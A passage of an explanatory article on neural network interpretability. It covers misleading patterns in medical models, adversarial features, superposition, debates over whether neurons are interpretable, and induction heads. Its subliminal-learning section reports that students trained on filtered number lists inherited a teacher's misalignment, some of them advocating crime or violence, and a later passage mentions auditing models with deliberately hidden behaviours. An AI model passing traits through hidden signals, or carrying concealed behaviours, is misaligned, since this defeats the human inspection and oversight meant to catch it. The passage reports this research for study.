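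Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model that uses a separate risk graph for each of 46 facts about the patient, plus ten charts for pairs of facts, and sums the results. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The original networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model was nearly as accurate as the networks.

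Its graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors presumably don't order this test for patients who look healthy, so the model had learned something about their judgement.

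A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. People can use a readable model trained on the same data to find misleading patterns that a network may have learned, but only if the readable model has learned them too.

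### Image patterns that people cannot see

Doctors could recognise the asthma pattern once they saw it written down, but image classifiers can use patterns that people can't see. Researchers had known for years that altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice could make a network mislabel it. They call such images adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations change patterns that help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as glitches.

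To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They chose a target category for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in that category, and changed its label to match. A photograph that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

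The new network classified the ordinary photographs with good accuracy. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have learned nothing useful about cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that this worked even when all the pictures from one category had received the same wrong label, which made their visible content misleading.

In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted a photograph until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's second-to-last layer as an unrelated target photograph. The result still looked more like the original than the target, but they gave it the target's label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new network trained on such pictures reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Networks with a different design gave similar results,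 so the pictures were not simply a coded copy of the first network's weights.

Li and colleagues doubted that these patterns are useful in general. They trained networks on the same kind of picture with three methods that don't use labels, including diffusion, which many image generators use. They measured how well what the networks learned supported classification, as a percentage of what training on ordinary photographs would have allowed. On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure was 31%, against 79% for pictures built from features that survive small alterations, which people can usually see. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of photographs, the lowest figures were 13% and 67%. They concluded that the invisible patterns are shortcuts that work for one style of training. This is a good reason not to assume that image generators depend on them as heavily as classifiers do. But the classifiers did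 use the patterns, which predicted the labels of new photographs.

Invisible patterns don't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes the ones that exploit a flaw in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the invisible patterns are small pieces of visible ones, which might make them easier to interpret than they seem.

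*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would also use the patterns to sort pictures if they could see them. The answer isn't obvious. An explanation of a classifier's output that mentions only ears and tails may leave out part of what caused that output. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless developers change how they train the network.

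### A preference passed on through numbers

Language models can also learn from features of their training data that people don't notice. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the data consisted only of numbers. *Nature* published the full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

The researchers told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, kept 10,000 of the rest, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on them for ten passes. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. It picked owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a teacher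 with no instructions about animals, or from teachers told they loved other animals, had no comparable effect.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained another teacher, based on the larger GPT-4.1, to write insecure computer code. Such training was already known to make models misbehave in other ways. They then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers this teacher generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, and some of these answers called for crime or violence. The rate was below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

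People who inspected the most common outputs found no subtle reference to owls that the filter had missed, and neither did a language model that the researchers used as a judge. When they put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its favourite animal didn't change. The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same initial weights.

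The gradient helps explain why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student has the same J. If it takes one small gradient step towards copying the teacher's new outputs, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped). The overlap between this change and the teacher's is dᵀJᵀJd, which is the squared length of Jd and can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in the rare case where the overlap is zero. This holds whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail.

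This version simplifies a theorem that Cloud and colleagues prove, and uses squared error as the loss. It covers one small step and gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

The photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that networks of different designs can learn. The number lists, however, seem to be connected to owls only for a network with the right starting weights. Someone who studied only the lists, however carefully, might therefore be unable to discover what a network would learn from them.

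In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, but found it fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to add to them. A setting called rank limits how complex the correction can be. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. When the trait being tested was a preference for wolves, one Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without any instructions.

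OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on similar settings. This matters because developers now train models on large amounts of text generated by other models. The K2-Horizon team, for instance, produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training data. Pre-training normally changes all the weights, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest that the effect may be weak when all the weights change. However, neither study tested training on anything close to 10 trillion tokens.

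## How patterns are stored across many neurons

NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud, took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) analysed a version with 80 hidden neurons and found that it stored each pronunciation across many of them. When they damaged the connections, its performance declined only gradually, and no single neuron was essential.

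Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained the network from different starting weights. The networks pronounced words equally well, but their individual neurons behaved completely differently, so labels for the neurons in one network would have been useless in the next. The networks resembled each other only in their patterns of activation across many neurons. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" as in "cat", the researchers calculated each hidden neuron's average activation, then grouped the pairings with the most similar averages. Vowels separated cleanly from consonants, and different networks produced similar groupings.

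NETtalk's hidden layer uses the distributed representation that Smolensky described, in which many items share the same neurons. Deleting one of these neurons would slightly affect many sounds, while someone who deleted MYCIN's tetracycline rule would know what the program had lost.

### Features as directions

The activations in a layer form a list of numbers, so one can picture them as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. For two neurons, this space is a plane. A feature is a property of the input or the planned output that the network represents internally. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

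To read a feature, one takes the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the two activations are 3 and 4, the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

A feature's direction need not line up with any single neuron. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent "plural" as (0.71, 0.71) and "question" as (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. But the first neuron responds equally to both, so viewed alone it would seem polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this misalignment as a cause of polysemantic neurons. In its example, neuron 1929 of the image classifier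 ResNet50 responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

Tilted features can be a disadvantage to a network. A cut-off at zero acts on each neuron separately, so it would remove the −0.71 and distort the reading of "question". *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of neural coding, the best arrangement gives each neuron a single meaning if activations can't be negative and activity uses energy. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), simple networks trained on data that fell into separate clusters developed many neurons that were each active mainly for one cluster. These results may not apply to large language models, where many neurons can have negative activations and ordinary training does not directly penalize activity.

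The assumption that features are directions is also open to question. It implies that adding two directions represents both features together, and that moving further in one direction represents more of the same feature. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents counterexamples to both, using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. Changing only the length of one vector steered a model towards four different tasks. Two other vectors each worked for their own task, but their sum produced behaviour that matched neither task.

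Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for such effects, so they show how a network can respond to a direction but don't establish how its own features normally behave. Hewitt rejects the complaint that the vectors are unnatural, but accepts that some directions may well behave as the assumption predicts. The safest view is that directions are an approximation that often works.

### More features than dimensions

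A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network with three features to store there must either drop one or let their directions overlap. Storing more features than dimensions this way is called superposition.

Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. A cut-off then sets negative readings to zero.

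| Active features | Point in the plane | Readings | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the cut-off recovers it exactly. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were. Researchers call these errors interference.

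The scheme therefore works when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once in about 0.03% of inputs, and the readings are wrong only in those. A network that reserved its two dimensions for two of the features would miss the third in the 1% of inputs where it appears. If each feature is active half the time, overlapping has no advantage, because both arrangements fail in 50% of inputs.

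In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained toy networks to see whether they would use this trick. One network had to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored four of them and then all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

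Most features of text are rare. Few passages mention Colorado or password cracking, for example. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, which keeps interference between features small. It was therefore reasonable to expect superposition in language models.

Storing more features than there are neurons would make a network hard to interpret. In the three-feature example, the first number goes up for feature 1 and down for features 2 and 3. When features are only tilted relative to the axes, rotating the axes gives each feature its own number again, but no rotation can line up three directions with two axes. Any features that seldom occur together could also share a neuron, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings would give no clue to the others.

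### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that early interpretability researchers studied closely, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the network with Chris Olah, revisits this period in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In 2019 the two found what looked like superposition, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They and their colleagues published the finding in 2020. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

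Early studies of language models also found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study in which a person scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also published in 2023, used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

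Many researchers stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into cleaner features. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that they gave up the advantages of direct reading. A direct reading doesn't rely on a second trained model, and researchers can remove the neurons it identifies to test what they do. They can also repeat the reading on a later version of the network and compare the results.

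### A small circuit for grammar

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged the belief that neurons are too tangled to use. They looked for circuits, sets of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with more than 450,000 neurons, unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The next word should be "have" rather than "has", because "secretaries" is plural.

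They scored each neuron by its estimated influence on the choice between the two verb forms and kept the most influential ones as a circuit. To test a circuit, they fixed every other neuron at its average activation. Suppose the full model scores "have" 5 points above "has", while a model with every neuron at its average scores them equally. If the circuit alone keeps a gap of 4.5, its "faithfulness" is 4.5/5, or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages. If the gap falls to 0.5, the circuit's "completeness" is 0.5/5, or 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness but 0 on completeness.

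About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, so the circuits were as small as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features. Earlier comparisons missed this partly because they measured each layer's total output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this mixing, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap.

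*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with small sets of neurons. If the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, a method can pick out a few that predict a behaviour very well, even though a different few would have predicted it equally well. The reverse test, which removed the circuit, helps here because the model would still have got the verb right if another set of neurons had been performing the same function.

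However, this result covers only a narrow task, choosing between two forms of one verb. A circuit can be small and effective even if each of its neurons also does something unrelated in other sentences. Arora and colleagues also found readable steps in a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons mapped the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

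### Cammarata's change of mind

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and published the essay in October 2026. It argues that researchers in the field, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If so, the neuron had one meaning all along, but nobody had a ready label for it. Neuron A in the toy complaints network was easy to misread in a similar way, because "sarcasm" seemed to fit until someone tried a sincere message.

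According to the essay, superposition would be useful in the circuit with the dogs only if later neurons recovered the car from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata found that none of them did, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

The most persuasive evidence comes from retraining, and it counts heavily against superposition as the explanation for neurons with several unrelated meanings in InceptionV1. If superposition happens because a network runs out of neurons, smaller networks should have more of these neurons. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with design changes that help deep layers to learn. In the small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. With size and training data unchanged, the design changes alone raised the share of interpretable neurons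 in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. However, this percentage depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are interpretable, and an image classifier may not be a good guide to a language model.

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but the step between them appears in versions of the network saved during training.

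This kind of grouping is easier to explain than superposition, because people can recover the reason for it. The reason may help less with prediction. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so knowing that a neuron's responses spread from "iy" to "do it yourself" is not enough to predict which phrase it will respond to next.

### How many neurons can people label?

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

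A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron computes two numbers from its input, passes one through a gating function, and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can have either sign. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the total look cleaner, because a neuron with unrelated positive and negative roles counts as two poles with one role each.

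Cammarata calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary and warns against relying on any single score. The result depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. The 2023 figure of 1.7% and the later figure of 90% also don't show a trend in the share of interpretable neurons, because the models, tools and standards all changed between them.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published stronger evidence for the claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model whose neurons, like K2-Horizon's, are mostly in experts. As well as checking which texts activate a neuron, they traced what drives it and which later parts of the network use its output. They then sorted these patterns of use into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

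They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. In one test, a judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. In another test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that the judge had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such guesses could undo. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

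That last test is hard to pass by luck, and together the tests are good evidence that people can usefully label most of this model's neurons. Few published critics of the two Goodfire texts deny this. Their criticisms mostly concern questions that remain after the labelling.

### What a label leaves out

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison. A random passage probably has nothing to do with Colorado, so even a rough description of a Colorado neuron would distinguish a passage that activates it from a random one most of the time. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but would miss part of what the neuron does. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

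Weak activations are also harder to describe. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the time. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat". The labelling tool had missed the connection because it used only the words before each activation, not the word that followed.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, give an example of the same blind spot in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Someone relying on that description might well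 call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has the same effect on the output each time.

Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it would still hold if a neuron added different concepts in different texts, but it weakens the old objection that a neuron's activation on a given input is usually an unreadable mixture.

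Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the weak activations hardly matter, neither do gaps in their labels. However, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this test removed no activations from one block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still about one and a half times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

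The division into experts might also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a network sends one expert only tokens about chemistry, every neuron in that expert will look like a chemistry neuron. In two models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard grouping method instead of the network's own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. It isn't clear that this applies to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

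### From labels to behaviour

*Media Monitor* also reports what other researchers told MIT Technology Review or had written about Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

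Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% describe different things, so both could be roughly right. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles whose main function people can name. Hilton's concerns how much of a model's workings people understand, and is better read as a judgement about scale than as a measurement. Each of XCON's 6,200 rules might have been readable by itself, but its engineers still struggled to work out how the rules would act together. People inspecting a network would face that problem on a far larger scale, even if every neuron were perfectly labelled.

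The test by inneratom-ai covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of models without separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still went up, because the larger models have so many more of them.

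| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are far above the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because the grammar circuit only has to get one verb right, whereas inneratom-ai's models have to predict every token almost as well as before. The smaller number is encouraging for an inspector with a specific question. But someone who wants to fully explain a single token from the largest Gemma 3 model has to consider 286,000 neurons. If 2–4% of those were not understood, which is Cammarata's estimate for a different model, each token would involve about 6,000 to 11,000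 unexplained neurons.

Labels can be useful even without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Looking for a known kind of problem is easier than anticipating one that nobody has seen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters replies to both Goodfire texts by recalling that anticipating such problems was one of the field's original aims. People write labels from the texts they have tried, and the tornado mode shows how a label can fit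 almost all of them and fail on a rare one.

Explaining behaviour from neuron labels also requires knowing how the neurons affect each other, which they do through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs there rather than in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, because in Llama 3.1 8B about 450,000 neurons all write to the same 4,096 numbers at each position. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the toy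 models remain a good guide to the residual stream.

In the three-feature example, this can mislead an inspector. Suppose one neuron writes to the residual stream in the direction (1, 0), and a later neuron reads from it in the direction (−0.5, 0.87). The connection between them has a strength of −0.5, which may only be a side effect of fitting three directions into a plane, even though it looks as if the first neuron is there to suppress the second. If the two features never occur together, the connection has no effect on what the network does.

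Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Unlike Linsefors, they also regard the neurons as polysemantic, but they expect the problem to remain even with a perfect set of features. Anthropic researchers had already seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. In a simple toy model, a connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit that the model was trained to implement. Measuring that effect requires running the network on examples, because a weight's size doesn't show whether the network relies on it.

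## How a network computes its next output

Someone has to run a network to find out which connections it relies on, and every run follows the same sequence of calculations, whatever the text. Most current language models are transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Their network translated between languages, but today's chatbots still use its main parts. The prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" is enough to show how those parts work.

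### From tokens to probabilities

Suppose each word and full stop in the prompt is one token. The network first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The 2017 network used 512 numbers per token. Both appearances of "cat" get the same embedding, so the network adds a second list that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Many newer models encode positions differently.

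In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a block of neurons then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, so earlier layers' results stay available unless a later layer cancels them out. Only attention connects the positions, so without it the prediction after the final "cat" would depend on nothing but that word and its position.

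An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three sets of learned weights, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head brings over. In symbols:

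Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. Softmax turns each row of this table into weights that add up to 1. Dot products tend to grow as d increases, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones would make the gradients used in training almost zero, so they divided the dot products by √d.

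Suppose the keys have four numbers each, so √d is 2. The query at the final "cat" has a dot product of 6 with the key at "sat", 2 with the key at "mat" and 0 with the key at "on". (This example leaves out the other positions to keep the sum short.) Dividing by 2 gives 3, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head multiplies the three values by these weights and adds them up. It then multiplies the total by learned weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the final "cat".

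A language model also blocks attention to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. During training, the text already contains the next token, and without this step the network could copy it.

Attention weights are easy to print, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped the weights would make models more interpretable. They noticed that different heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". But a weight of 0.84 on "sat" shows only where the head got its information. The information itself is in the value, another list of unlabelled numbers.

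The block of neurons works much like the toy complaints network, with a cut-off at zero between two tables of weights. After the last layer, the network uses the residual stream at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A separate step then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. If "sat" has a probability of 0.7 and "slept" has 0.1, a random draw will produce "slept" about one time in ten. An explanation of why a model wrote "slept" may therefore have to include chance as well as the probability the network gave the word. The program adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the network again to get the next one.

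Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, write out a complete one-layer transformer in six equations. A larger model repeats much the same steps in each layer, so the arithmetic is known. But the equations apply to any weights, and the weights determine what the network does with a given prompt. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies in training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us".

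### Completing a repeated pattern

Researchers have worked out one of these strategies in detail. In the example prompt, "sat" followed "cat" the first time, so it is a good prediction when "cat" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit that predicts the word this way, using two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there, so the residual stream at "sat" now records that the previous token was "cat". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the final "cat", its query matches keys that carry this record, so it gives most of its attention weight to "sat". It copies "sat" and raises that token's score in the output. If the model writes "sat", the same two heads then raise the score of "on", and the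 process continues through the rest of the sentence.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a memorised table of common word pairs couldn't predict. One could write this behaviour as an if-then rule: if the current token appeared earlier, predict the token that followed it. Unlike a MYCIN rule, though, the head has no cut-off below which it stops affecting the conclusion. It adds to the score of one token, while other parts of the network may add to the scores of others.

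The circuit also lets a model use new information without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning that NETtalk lacked. Olsson and colleagues measured it in 34 transformers by calculating how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. A gap of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer, where no head can use another's output, did not develop induction heads and gained little of the ability.

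Induction heads could appear alongside in-context learning without causing it, so the researchers changed some models to let each key include part of the previous token's key, which does the first head's job in advance. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The researchers also removed induction heads from trained models. In small models that had attention but no blocks of neurons, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, and they called the overall case for those "preliminary and indirect".

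"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" shows how models' predictions on the opening paragraph of Harry Potter changed while these heads formed. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the paragraph, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the models predicted it again. Someone who knew about the circuit could have predicted this error, which is a good sign that the explanation is more than plausible.

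Later research supports the claim that induction heads matter, but suggests they are only part of the explanation. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy to chance on a task with artificial sequences. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads, but still better than chance.

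However, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that "function vector" heads, which compute a representation of the task itself, are mainly responsible for in-context learning when a prompt contains a few worked examples. This was true of the 12 models they compared, especially the larger ones. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. The two results are compatible because Olsson and colleagues measured average improvement over long texts, which includes a lot of plain repetition. One simple circuit now looks unlikely to explain most in-context learning in large models, although it was easy to hope in 2022 that it would.

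*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another type of attention head, the "symbolic induction head". These heads contribute to tasks about relations between items, and their outputs resemble function vectors. If Newell and Simon were right that analysis of anything intelligent will reveal symbols, heads like these are a natural place to look for them.

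### Adding on a clock face

Arithmetic lets researchers compare a learned method with a written one step by step. Park's example, a small network from the study by Nanda and colleagues, is a one-layer transformer. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37.

The network's rotations are easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where an hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network doesn't hold the angles themselves, though. It holds their cosines and sines, and to combine those it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

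cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For x = 270°, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For y = 150°, they are −0.87 and 0.5. So:

cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for two o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Two o'clock scores 1, one o'clock and three o'clock each score 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

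On a single clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it would score 0.998, which is almost the same. The network avoids this problem by using five clocks at once. Adding 1 moves their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, and only the right answer lines up on all five. If the clocks counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

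Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed an expression in the sines and cosines of a single clock. Replacing those neurons' activations with the values of their expressions raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. The researchers also identified ten directions in the neurons' activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each clock. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

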